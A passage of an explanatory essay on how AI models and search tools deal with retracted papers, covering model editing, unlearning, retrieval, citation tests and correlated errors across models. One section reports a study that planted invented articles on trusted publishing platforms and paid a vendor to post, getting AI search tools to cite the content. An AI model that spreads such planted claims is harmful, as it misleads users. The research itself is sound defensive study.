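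ROME treats a grid of weights at that point, *W*, as a lookup table. A list of numbers that represents the subject, *k*, goes in, and another list that represents what the model has learned about it comes out. To make the model place the Space Needle in Rome, say, the method works out the output *v* that would produce that answer. It then replaces *W* with a new grid, *W*′, for which

*W*′*k* = *v*

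and chooses the *W*′ that disturbs the outputs for other subjects as little as possible.

That last condition protects unrelated facts, but it also explains why related answers often stay the same. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it no longer follows the fabricated tablet's name with a claim of benefit. A doctor then asks which drugs prevent flare-ups in rheumatoid arthritis. The question starts from the disease, which has a different *k*, so the model may still list the tablet. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that their edits work in only one direction.

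In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues used 5,000 edits to test whether changing one fact in a model also changes related facts. If a model learns that someone has a new brother, for example, its answers about the rest of the family should change too. The editing methods often failed to make such changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, which is an argument for giving a model the retraction when it is asked the question.

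Model editing performs worse in more realistic tests. Wanli Yang and colleagues, in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), found that earlier studies had often given the model part of the correct answer during testing. Without that help, the average success rate fell from more than 95% to 38.5%. When the researchers made edits one after another, as a developer would have to, the methods broke down by about 1,000 edits, far fewer than the roughly 64,000 entries in the Retraction Watch database.

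Retractions also fit this method badly because an edit needs a new answer. An edit can replace Seattle with another city as the Space Needle's location, but a retraction usually leaves a claim unsupported without showing that the opposite is true. The developer would have to write in "nobody has good evidence for this" and revise it if another team ran a proper trial.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove what a model learned from particular documents without retraining it from scratch. In the simplest version, the developer reverses normal training by adjusting the weights to make the chosen text less likely. The developer also keeps training the model on other text, because otherwise it soon gets worse at everything.

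Unlearning methods often hide information without removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used several such methods to try to remove a set of facts from models, then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the remaining facts, which they could not have guessed from the retraining.

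Hiding a retracted paper might be good enough, since few people will deliberately try to bring back a discredited arthritis trial, but it could come back by accident. Companies routinely store each weight with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models retained on average 21% of the material they were supposed to have forgotten before this kind of compression, and 83% after it. Unlearning had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding them mostly undid the changes.

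Making models forget retracted papers is arguably the wrong aim. If a patient brings a doctor a printout of the tablet trial and the doctor asks an AI system about it, the useful answer is that the journal retracted the trial for fabricated data. A model that had forgotten the trial could base its answer only on the abstract, which looks convincing.

### Labelling documents by source

A developer can label each training document with its source instead of removing bad text. People read a medical journal and an anonymous forum differently, but in ordinary training a model gets both as plain text.

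Allen-Zhu and Li showed why a label might help. They mixed biographies that they wanted a model to learn with seven times as much junk, made up of biographies of a vast number of other invented people. The model still saw each useful biography 100 times, but it learned up to 20 times less from them than it did without the junk. When the researchers put a special symbol in front of the useful documents, the loss was only about a factor of two, even though nobody had told the model what the symbol meant. However, the junk in this experiment was facts not worth storing, and none of it contradicted the useful text.

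Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested source labels on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left the labels out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way did as well on ten standard tests as one trained normally on 50% more text. It scored 38.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, compared with 35.2 for a model trained normally on the same amount of text.

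The labels also gave the researchers some control over the finished model. It answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when they put the address of a trivia site in front of the questions, and 53.6% when they used the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a meaningless string of characters, average performance on the tests was exactly the same, so the benefit of the labels doesn't show that the model learned which websites to trust. The label seems to help mainly by showing which documents belong together. The researchers don't know whether the model then learns which groups are useful or just organises what it learns more efficiently. They also trained each model only once, which makes small differences such as the one on TruthfulQA hard to interpret.

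Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested trust more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", together with questions and answers about each alias. Every statement began with one of two random tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did. For example, if the second tag introduced "abc is Socrates", the answers about abc would describe somebody else.

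Then they trained the model on new statements with the same tags but no questions or answers, so only the tag indicated whether a statement was reliable. The model answered questions about the new aliases better if the statement had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to take in more from a source that had been right before. The effect was small but grew with model size. In one version of the test, the model did even better with a tag it had never seen, which the researchers couldn't explain.

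Another version more closely resembles a good journal publishing a bad paper. The researchers made the tags only 95% accurate, so the reliable source was occasionally wrong and the unreliable one occasionally right. The model absorbed the reliable source's false statements more than the unreliable source's true ones, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false statements and supported the true ones. It had learned how reliable each source usually was, and this influenced it more than the evidence about the particular claim.

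A developer could avoid this by tagging each paper as retracted or not retracted, instead of tagging its source. The experiments with random tags suggest that a model could learn the difference, but none of these three studies tried it with real retractions. The reviews and news stories that repeat a retracted finding would also need the tag, but no database lists them.

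## What happens when models search vetted databases

A developer who can't reliably correct a model's weights can instead give the model the right documents when a user asks a question. The offline models that Thelwall tested recognised fewer than one in five famous retractions, and he concluded that models can hardly tell retracted studies from valid ones unless they check online. Tests so far suggest that tools searching a vetted collection of papers often don't do much better, because the collection contains the retracted paper and the retraction warning gets lost somewhere between the index and the answer.

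### From the index to the answer

To build an index, software typically cuts each document into passages of a few hundred words. A program called an embedding model then turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the tool turns that into a list as well and looks for the closest matches. A common measure of closeness is

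similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ × ‖*d*‖)

where *q* is the list for the question and *d* the list for a passage. The top half multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom half divides by the lists' overall sizes, so that long lists of big numbers get no advantage. A score near one means that the passage is about the same thing as the question, and it has nothing to do with whether the paper still stands.

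The index doesn't change until someone refreshes it, which is why Company B in the tablet example kept citing a retracted trial. Live search has a milder version of the same problem. *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, a November 2026 study of AI search agents, found that the agents share stored copies of web pages across users' accounts, so a doctor may get a copy fetched earlier for someone else. The study also measured how long the copies last, which matters because a delay of a few hours in picking up a retraction is hardly a problem, but a delay of months is.

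Splitting documents into passages can also separate a paper's text from its retraction label. A 5,000-word article makes about 17 passages of 300 words, and if the publisher has put "RETRACTED:" in front of the title, only the first passage contains it. The other 16, including the one with the main result, look like passages from any other paper unless the software copies the title onto each one.

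The text of a retracted paper often has no retraction label. Gracia searched peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers for training models, for 38,422 retracted papers and estimated that it holds about 12,200 of them. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The catalogue OpenAlex had correctly marked nearly all the papers in Gracia's other sample, so the information usually exists, but in a database field that nobody has joined to the text. A search index built from the same files would also lack that information.

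Next the tool ranks what it has found. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), AI search engines rewrite each question into new search queries every time they answer, rank pages by how closely they match those queries in meaning, and cite mostly from the top. This works against retraction notices. A doctor's question about whether a tablet prevents flare-ups closely resembles the abstract of the trial, while the notice may say only that the editors have lost confidence in the patient records. Chauhan makes the same argument about negative results, which often describe methods or failed effects in words that someone hoping for a positive result wouldn't use in a question. The notice may come first if one of the rewritten queries includes the word "retraction", but the queries generated for the next user may not include it.

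The tool may also find a different copy of the paper, such as a preprint. In the small study of retracted journal articles, most of the preprints had no warning, and a preprint matches the question as well as the journal's version does.

Finally, the model gets the best passages along with the question and writes an answer. A warning that has survived this far can still be lost at this step. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examines how models with search fail to use evidence that their own searches found. This step can also go wrong when the documents are sound. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports that one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries has no support in the sources they cite. Still, GPT-4o mini gave papers extremely low scores when it read the retraction notice in place of the abstract. So a prominent warning seems to work,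 but a short one among ten passages is much less certain to.

### Nine tools and 15 retracted articles

The fullest test of these tools is *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, anaesthetists at the Medical University of Graz in Austria. They tested six general chatbots and three research tools (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) on the ten most cited retracted articles and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025. The articles included Wakefield's vaccine paper and a 2020 trial of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19.

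For each article they asked every tool five questions:

1. Give an overview of publications on the article's keywords.
2. Give relevant articles on that topic.
3. Summarise the article, identified by title and authors.
4. Is the article retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

That makes 675 questions, and they asked each one twice. A tool counted as handling an article fully correctly only if it got all five right. It got no credit if it used the article without mentioning its retraction, or if it called the article "controversial" or "heavily criticized".

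| Tool | Articles handled fully correctly (of 15) | Articles cited without warning in topic overviews (of 15) | Questions where the rating changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
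| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

Fifteen articles is a small sample. If they were a random draw, ChatGPT 5's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%, so its lead over the other chatbots may well be luck. The plausible range for a tool that scored zero is 0% to 20%, which doesn't overlap with ChatGPT 5's, so the gap between the best chatbot and the research tools is probably real.

A research tool could get some answers right and still score zero if it always failed the same question. Consensus and ScienceOS kept nine of the 15 articles out of their overviews or flagged them. A tool also got credit for leaving an article out of its overview, even if it had never found the article. When the researchers later had the tools look for comparable unretracted articles, the tools found them in up to 90% of cases. This suggests that the tools had excluded some of the retracted articles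 rather than failed to find them, but the later test used newer versions of the tools.

The team tested OpenEvidence separately because it covers only medicine. Its licensed journal articles bring it closest to what advocates of vetted databases have in mind. Labenbacher and colleagues report that it did well on topic overviews but handled only 2 of 13 articles fully correctly.

The researchers suggest that several of the specialised tools rely on static databases which nobody regularly synchronises with sources such as PubMed. They say this "may explain" why those tools did worse, but that their study can't determine the cause. Another possibility is that the general chatbots did better because they search the open web, where journalists and bloggers have written a lot about famous retractions. A tool restricted to scientific papers can't find that coverage. If this is right, a strict whitelist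 sometimes excludes the pages that would have revealed a retraction.

The researchers report that the tools handled the newest retractions and the famous ones equally badly, which doesn't fit either explanation very well. A stale database should do worst on the newest retractions, and news coverage should help most with the famous ones. The results include only five recent articles, so this is weak evidence either way.

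The test also treats every retraction alike. One of the 15 articles is the Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its authors retracted it in 2018 over flaws in how they had assigned people to diets, and published a reanalysis with similar results at the same time. Citing the old version without a warning is a mistake, but it wouldn't badly mislead the user about diet.

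The team used free versions between June and September 2025, and paid versions may have been better even then. Thirteen of the articles were medical. ChatGPT 4 generated the keywords for the first two questions, which may have given OpenAI's models a small advantage.

### Other tests, up to October 2026

Reporters had found a similar result slightly earlier. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a June 2025 test with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit's answers referred to 5 of the papers, Perplexity's to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA's to 17 and Consensus's to 18, all without mentioning the retractions.

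A chatbot may rarely use retracted papers because it is cautious or because it is bad at finding them. For *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question was about, so DeepSeek's low count may reflect poor searching rather than caution.

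The chatbots in Konradin Metze's study had an easier task, since the user had already asked which papers on a list were retracted. They still missed more than half of the retractions, and the false-alarm rates reported by Retraction Watch imply that about three in ten of their warnings, or more, were wrong. Metze considers their vaguer replies useless in practice, which seems a bit harsh. A chatbot that told its user to double-check a few truly doubtful papers would save time, but these chatbots missed too many retractions for that. Metze's team pasted a reference list into the chatbots, and Thelwall, who wasn't involved, pointed out that a conscientious author might well do the same as a shortcut.

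All of these results are from 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. The newest evidence is much more limited. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It named a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most directly relevant study and described it as peer-reviewed. The journal had retracted that paper in April 2017. They then asked for a trustworthy article on TIGIT, a molecule that helps regulate the immune system, and ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation". The journal had retracted that paper in July 2024 for falsified data.

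Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, and people who write about a problem tend to publish the examples that show it. But these were fairly easy tests. The user asked for trustworthy work both times, one retraction was more than nine years old, and Wansink's troubles are famous. The problem clearly still existed in October 2026, but nobody seems to have repeated the Graz test on models from late 2026, so how much it has shrunk is unknown.

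### Why an approved website can carry an unvetted page

Retracted papers at least went through editorial review before publication, but many of the websites that AI search tools rely on publish almost anything. A domain filter treats all the pages on a site the same way.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested how easily a stranger can exploit this. They first asked ten AI search tools a fixed set of questions and recorded the 17,211 citations in their answers. The top 20 sites supplied between 21% and 71% of citations, depending on the tool. On average, about eight of each tool's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. The researchers then opened accounts on 22 publishing platforms and found it fairly easy to register and post on 15 of them.

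In April 2026 the researchers published 27 articles on nine such platforms. A third of the articles described a concept they had invented, a third promoted an invented product, and the rest argued for an opinion on a subject people already discuss. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers so they could recognise its content in an answer even without a link. They questioned all ten tools every day for a week.

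Eight of the ten tools cited the invented concept within seven days. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, notes that four of them (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) serve the English-language web. After first citing the concept, a tool cited the planted articles in an average of 63% of its later answers, and 32% of those answers repeated one of the distinctive details.

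The tools used the articles on the other two topics much less. Only three tools cited the opinion pieces and three cited the articles on the invented product, and fewer than 5% of the later answers repeated their details. DeepSeek cited none of the articles. Across all three topics, 17.5% of the week's 1,004 answers cited a planted page. The team then tried ten more invented topics, and nine of them got at least one citation or repeated detail.

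The choice of website mattered a great deal. In a separate comparison of matched articles, the one on a favoured platform always appeared first. The best result for a neglected platform took 20 posts, and 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site got no citations in a week. The tools' preferences therefore keep some material out, which supports ranking by source, but manipulators can also use those preferences to choose where to post. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a network that does this commercially, explains that such operators don't need their own websites because they can publish on platforms that search engines already trust. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research technique. The vendor put up 13 posts in 28 minutes, and the Chinese tool Doubao cited one of them within an hour. This single purchase shows only that the service can work.

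An invented concept is the easiest case because nobody else has written about it, so every search for it leads to the planted pages. A false claim about aspirin would have to compete with thousands of sound ones, and the weak results for the opinion pieces suggest that this competition offers some protection. The study also counted citations whether or not the answer endorsed the claim, so an answer that said the only source was a blog post would have counted. The danger is probably greatest for subjects that little has been written about, such as a new supplement or a rare side effect.

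The result applies less to a list of five health organisations, where strangers can't post whatever they like. But approving a whole site can mislead even there. ClinicalTrials.gov, which is on the allowed list in OpenAI's sample medical search, publishes entries written by the trials' own sponsors. The site carries a warning that the US government doesn't review the science of every entry, so it is a mistake for a model to treat an entry as a government finding.

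Liu and colleagues also deleted all their articles after 11 days and kept querying the tools. Citations fell but didn't stop, and Doubao was still citing the deleted pages about the invented concept four days later, when the experiment ended. A tool that keeps citing deleted pages can presumably also keep citing the unmarked version of a paper after its publisher adds a warning.

### Checking every citation against retraction data

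The obvious fix is to check whether each paper has been retracted before the user sees the answer. Software looks up the paper's identifier in the Retraction Watch database or a similar list, then removes the paper or attaches a warning. This avoids most of the problems with passages and rankings, because the check works even if the text never contained a warning.

Some evidence suggests that adding retraction data helps. After its poor result in June 2025, Consensus began to use retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When MIT Technology Review repeated its test in August, Consensus cited five retracted papers, down from 18. That is a big improvement for a fairly simple change, but the test reused the same 21 papers, and Consensus still cited nearly a quarter of them. The Graz team tested the July version of Consensus, so the tool's zero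 may already have been out of date when the study appeared.

Other companies did less. Elicit said in 2025 that it removed papers OpenAlex had flagged and was still working on adding other sources. Ai2 said that its tool didn't automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity replied only that it doesn't claim to be 100% accurate. Any of them may have changed their practices since then.

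Labenbacher and colleagues think research tools should exclude retracted papers by default or clearly flag them. They think general chatbots should usually keep these papers and say they were retracted, because people have historical and other reasons to ask about them. Flagging seems better for both, because a tool that had deleted the tablet trial couldn't warn a doctor who asked about it by name.

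Chauhan proposes a score that would reward tools for getting this right:

*R* = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

If there are no supporting citations, the bottom of the fraction counts as one. Suppose that Company C's answer about the tablet has eight citations that support its claims, and one of them is the retracted trial, with no warning. Then

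*R* = 1 − 1/8 = 0.875

If the answer states that the journal has retracted the trial, the score rises to 1. Discussing a retraction as history does not lower the score. Irrelevant references do not raise it, because the fraction includes only citations that support a claim.

The score is easy to compute from public data, but it can mislead. Chauhan estimates that a tool citing broadly from PubMed would often get about 0.998 without any check, because retracted papers are rare. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, ten of them about fraudulent research, and a tool scores 0.5 on those ten and 1 on the rest. Its average is 0.995, which looks excellent. Chauhan therefore wants the score to focus on contested and fraud-prone subjects, where retractions are concentrated.

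A tool can also score perfectly while giving the wrong answer. Company A's model answered from its weights that the tablet halves flare-ups and cited nothing, so its score is 1 − 0/1 = 1. Company C's answer would also score 1 if it cited the 2022 review that repeats the trial's result instead of the trial itself. And if a tool wrongly flagged half the sound papers it found, that would not lower its score. A fairer test would also count false warnings and check whether the answer repeats the retracted claim, with or without a citation.

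The check also has blind spots, because it can find only retractions that somebody has recorded. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, avoids calling its database comprehensive because people have to compile it by hand. *Predicting retracted research* notes that the database lacks some "stealth" retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper without announcing it. A check that looks only for the word "retracted" will also miss expressions of concern.

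The software also has to identify each paper correctly. A preprint has its own identifier, which may have no link to the retracted journal version. The librarian Aaron Tay, who tested academic search tools with retracted papers in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, points to another gap in PDFs that users upload themselves. A doctor who saved the tablet trial in 2022 and uploads it today gives the model a copy with no retraction notice. A tool could read the title from the file and look it up, but someone has to build that step.

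The larger gap is unreliable papers that no journal has retracted, such as the tablet trial in its first three years. Oransky and others suggest giving models more context for these papers, including the reviewers' reports and the criticisms that researchers post on PubPeer, a website for commenting on published papers. Critics often raise problems there long before a journal acts. But anyone can post on PubPeer, so a strict whitelist would probably exclude it.

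## What happens when many systems rely on the same sources

A retraction check can catch only the retractions on the list it uses. If every research tool uses the Retraction Watch database, every tool will miss the same unannounced retraction. A doctor who asked ten such tools about the arthritis tablet could get the same wrong answer ten times. The answer would seem well confirmed, although all ten tools got it from one fabricated trial.

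Errors are correlated when systems make them together more often than chance would produce. Correlation makes agreement between systems much weaker evidence that their answers are correct, even though it doesn't make any single answer worse.

### Counting independent voices

Survey researchers met this problem long ago. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so a pollster learns less from ten people on one street than from ten strangers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) borrows the survey formula, which dates from the 1960s, and applies it to language models. For *n* systems,

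effective number of independent voices = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) is the average correlation between the errors of any two systems. It is 0 if one system's error gives no clue about whether another has also gone wrong, and 1 if they always go wrong on the same questions. For ten systems with a *ρ* of 0.5,

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5 ≈ 1.8

The formula comes from averaging several answers. Independent errors partly cancel, so the variance of an average of *n* answers is 1/*n* of the variance of one answer. Correlated errors cancel less, and the fraction becomes (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. The effective number is how many independent systems would give an average with the same variance.

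The effective number of independent systems can never exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between them, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand systems are equivalent to no more than two independent ones. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the most repetitive model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

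Juries face a version of the same problem. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if jurors judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough jury will almost certainly reach the right verdict. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) object that real jurors all see the same evidence, so adding jurors can raise the majority's chance of being right only as far as the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. The tablet trial was misleading, so another hundred careful readers would also have been wrong.

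### Three models and 161 retractions

Thelwall's offline test, in which three models recognised only 12% to 18% of famous retractions, also recorded whether they recognised the same ones.

| Models that recognised the retraction | Papers | Papers expected if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 98.3 |
| One | 13 | 52.9 |
| Two | 9 | 9.3 |
| All three | 14 | 0.5 |

The expected numbers come from multiplying the models' separate miss rates. The models missed 82%, 84% and 88% of the retractions, so if their errors were independent, all three would have missed about 161 × 0.82 × 0.84 × 0.88 ≈ 98 of the same papers.

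The average correlation between pairs of models in this table is about 0.65, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. OpenAI's model missed 132 retractions. A user who also asked the other two models would have found only seven of those, compared with about 34 if the models had been independent.

Thelwall thinks it reasonable to assume that the models' training data overlapped, though he didn't examine the data. The assumption is plausible because developers draw on Wikipedia and many of the same web crawls.

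Differences in fame between the papers could produce much the same pattern. Suppose that 16 of the 161 retractions were notorious, and that each model had a 90% chance of recognising each of those and a 7% chance of recognising each of the other 145. If the models were otherwise independent, all three would miss about 117 papers and all three would catch about 12, close to the real 125 and 14. I chose these numbers to fit, so this example shows only that differences in fame could be enough to explain the pattern.

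The two explanations also overlap, because a notorious retraction leaves more text in every developer's collection, even if no two collections share a page. To separate them, someone could group the papers by how much has been written online about each retraction. If the models still missed the same papers within each group, shared documents would become the more likely cause.

### Shared mistakes across hundreds of models

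Larger studies find correlated errors on questions unrelated to retractions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

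Models from the same company, or built on the same design, shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A buyer who picks two suppliers for variety may therefore get two nearly identical models.

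Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the effective-number formula to models that judge which of two answers is better. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five smaller models two styles of instruction. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three much stronger judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

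Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause. When they adjusted for how difficult the smaller models had found each question, the correlation among the strongest models barely changed on one test and fell slightly on another.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the shared errors in both studies. If the key is wrong on a question, every good model will be marked wrong for answering it correctly. This would affect the best models most because they make few other errors.

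### Algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who all plant one variety of a crop can lose everything to a single disease. By analogy, algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can do harm even without the rare disasters that people usually worry about.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm instead ranks the candidates itself, it may spot a good one whom the first firm's ranking placed too low.

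Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, when two firms can use the same algorithm, there is a level of accuracy at which each does better by using it whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

The severity of this problem is disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. That result doesn't carry over directly to sources of information, because two doctors can use the same correct answer, whereas two firms can't hire the same person.

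For doctors, sharing a source mainly changes how errors are distributed. Suppose that ten hospitals each rely on a source that gets about 3% of treatments wrong. If the sources are unrelated, about 26% of treatments will be wrong in at least one hospital, but almost none will be wrong in all ten. If the hospitals share one source, about 3% of treatments will be wrong in all ten and the rest in none. The average number of errors is the same in both cases.

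When ten hospitals use separate sources, they sometimes disagree, which gives someone a reason to check. A shared source is easier to correct, because one correction reaches all ten, provided they don't keep old copies.

### How concentrated AI search is

AI search tools favour a small number of news outlets, though some tools do so much more than others. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, which covers conversations from spring 2025, the top 20 outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models. Reuters alone received 22.8%. The top 20 received 31.9% of the news citations from Google's models and 28.5% of those from Perplexity's.

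In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher (2026) compared how concentrated citations and web traffic were among news outlets, using an index that competition regulators apply to markets. In the typical country, citations were more concentrated than traffic for all five tools, by factors ranging from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini. Some of the gap may be unavoidable, since an answer has room for only a few sources.

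The tools also resembled one another more than their shared preference for popular outlets would explain. Each tool's ranking of outlets correlated with the outlets' traffic at about 0.51. If popularity were all the rankings had in common, any two would correlate at about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51), but they correlated at 0.65.

Other studies suggest less reliance on the same sources. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran almost 56,000 queries and found that six AI tools spread their citations slightly more evenly than Google and Bing. About 37% of the websites in the study appeared only in the AI tools' results. But an AI answer cited 4.3 pages on average, while a page of ordinary search results listed 10.3, so each reader saw less of that variety.

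*Scoring With the Engine* (2026) found hardly any overlap in what four tools cited. Of the 528 pages they cited on one day in June, 96.4% appeared in only one tool, and only one website appeared in all four. The set of questions was small, and different pages aren't necessarily independent sources. Four newspapers can print the same Reuters story, and four health websites can summarise the same fabricated trial. Correlated errors depend mostly on where the claims on the cited pages came from, and none of these studies traced that.

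AI tools can cite even famous outlets at very different rates. According to IPPR's *Revealed*, an analysis by a British think tank, ChatGPT used the *Guardian* in 58% of its answers to news questions and the *Telegraph* in 4%. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, the most popular news source in Britain. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that the BBC appeared in 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews and 36% of Perplexity's answers. IPPR partly blames unclear rules about how AI companies may use news, so an outlet's absence needn't mean that anyone judged it unreliable.

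### What shared lists leave out

A whitelist excludes some true claims, and the loss is worse when developers share the same list. In the earlier worked example, the whitelist excluded 20% of true claims. If three developers used independent, equally strict lists, all three would exclude a given true claim only 0.8% of the time. If they shared one list, all three would exclude it 20% of the time, and a user who tried all three tools would not find it.

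Many of the excluded sources have never been rated. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* identified 1,795 news sites that AI tools had cited, and 28.5% of them had no score in the combined ratings from Lin and colleagues. The unrated sites included the big Chinese portals 163.com and Sina, the Russian business site RBC and the Spanish sports paper *AS*. They supplied about 19% of the news citations. A developer who allowed only highly rated sites would exclude all of them, whatever their quality.

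English-language outlets seem to have an advantage. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* describes an audit of Microsoft Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 election, in which the tool relied heavily on British and American sources whatever the question's language. It is harder to say how outlets in small languages fare, because Carragher's main citation counts come from questions in English, weighted towards the United States.

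Carragher found that state-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations to a country's own news sites when questions were asked in the local language, compared with 6.0% when they were asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference. A whitelist that excluded state media would fix this, but it might leave very little to cite in some languages.

There is less evidence on local news, and nobody seems to have directly measured how shared whitelists affect it. The ownership records that Carragher compiled from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata give some idea of the likely effect. They covered 70.1% of news traffic but only 28.8% of news sites, because the missing sites were mostly small. They were also less accurate for small outlets. When checked against a directory of American newspapers, they listed the right owner for 73.5% of the papers, but those papers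 had 91.9% of the traffic. Most of the errors were out-of-date entries. A list of approved sources compiled from public records would probably have the same gaps, and errors in a small-town paper's entry could go unnoticed for years.

### Can less communication help?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that a community of scientists can be more likely to find the truth if its members know less about each other's results. This is another argument for keeping sources separate.

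A medical example illustrates his model. Doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that, unknown to them, is very slightly better. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, then updates that belief using their own patients' results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. Only patients who take the new drug provide information about it.

Now suppose the new drug gets a series of poor results by chance. If every doctor sees every result, they may all stop prescribing it at once, and then no new evidence can show that they were wrong. If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, news of the poor results spreads slowly, and somebody is likely to keep using the drug long enough for its advantage to show. However, the whole community then takes longer to agree.

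If every hospital consulted AI systems that relied on the same approved sources, medicine would look more like the fully connected community. One misleading early trial could put everyone off a good drug, and researchers might stop testing it.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with many other settings and found that the benefit mostly disappeared. Zollman had given the new drug a success rate of 50.1%, against 50% for the old one. With ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients per round, the sparse network's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug's rate was 51%, and disappeared at 52.5%. Adding doctors or patients also shrank it. In a community of 100, the sparse network reached the truth 100% of the time and the fully connected one 99.12%, but the sparse network took 1,977 rounds on average,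 compared with 20 for the fully connected one.

They accept that sparse networks can help when a question is hard, the community is small and data are scarce, but they point out that this is an odd time to hide data from people. It would be better to have some researchers persist with an unpopular theory, or to demand more evidence before anyone settles the question. They also cite work on communities where some members are only trying to persuade others of their view. More communication helped in those communities, which matters for a literature that contains paper mills.

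Zollman's position is now close to this. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), he writes that diversity helps with difficult problems but has little value in easy ones, and that many ways of preserving it slow down agreement or divide a community into camps. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better with limited information. These experiments give the idea some support outside the models, though solving puzzles in a laboratory is very different from medicine.
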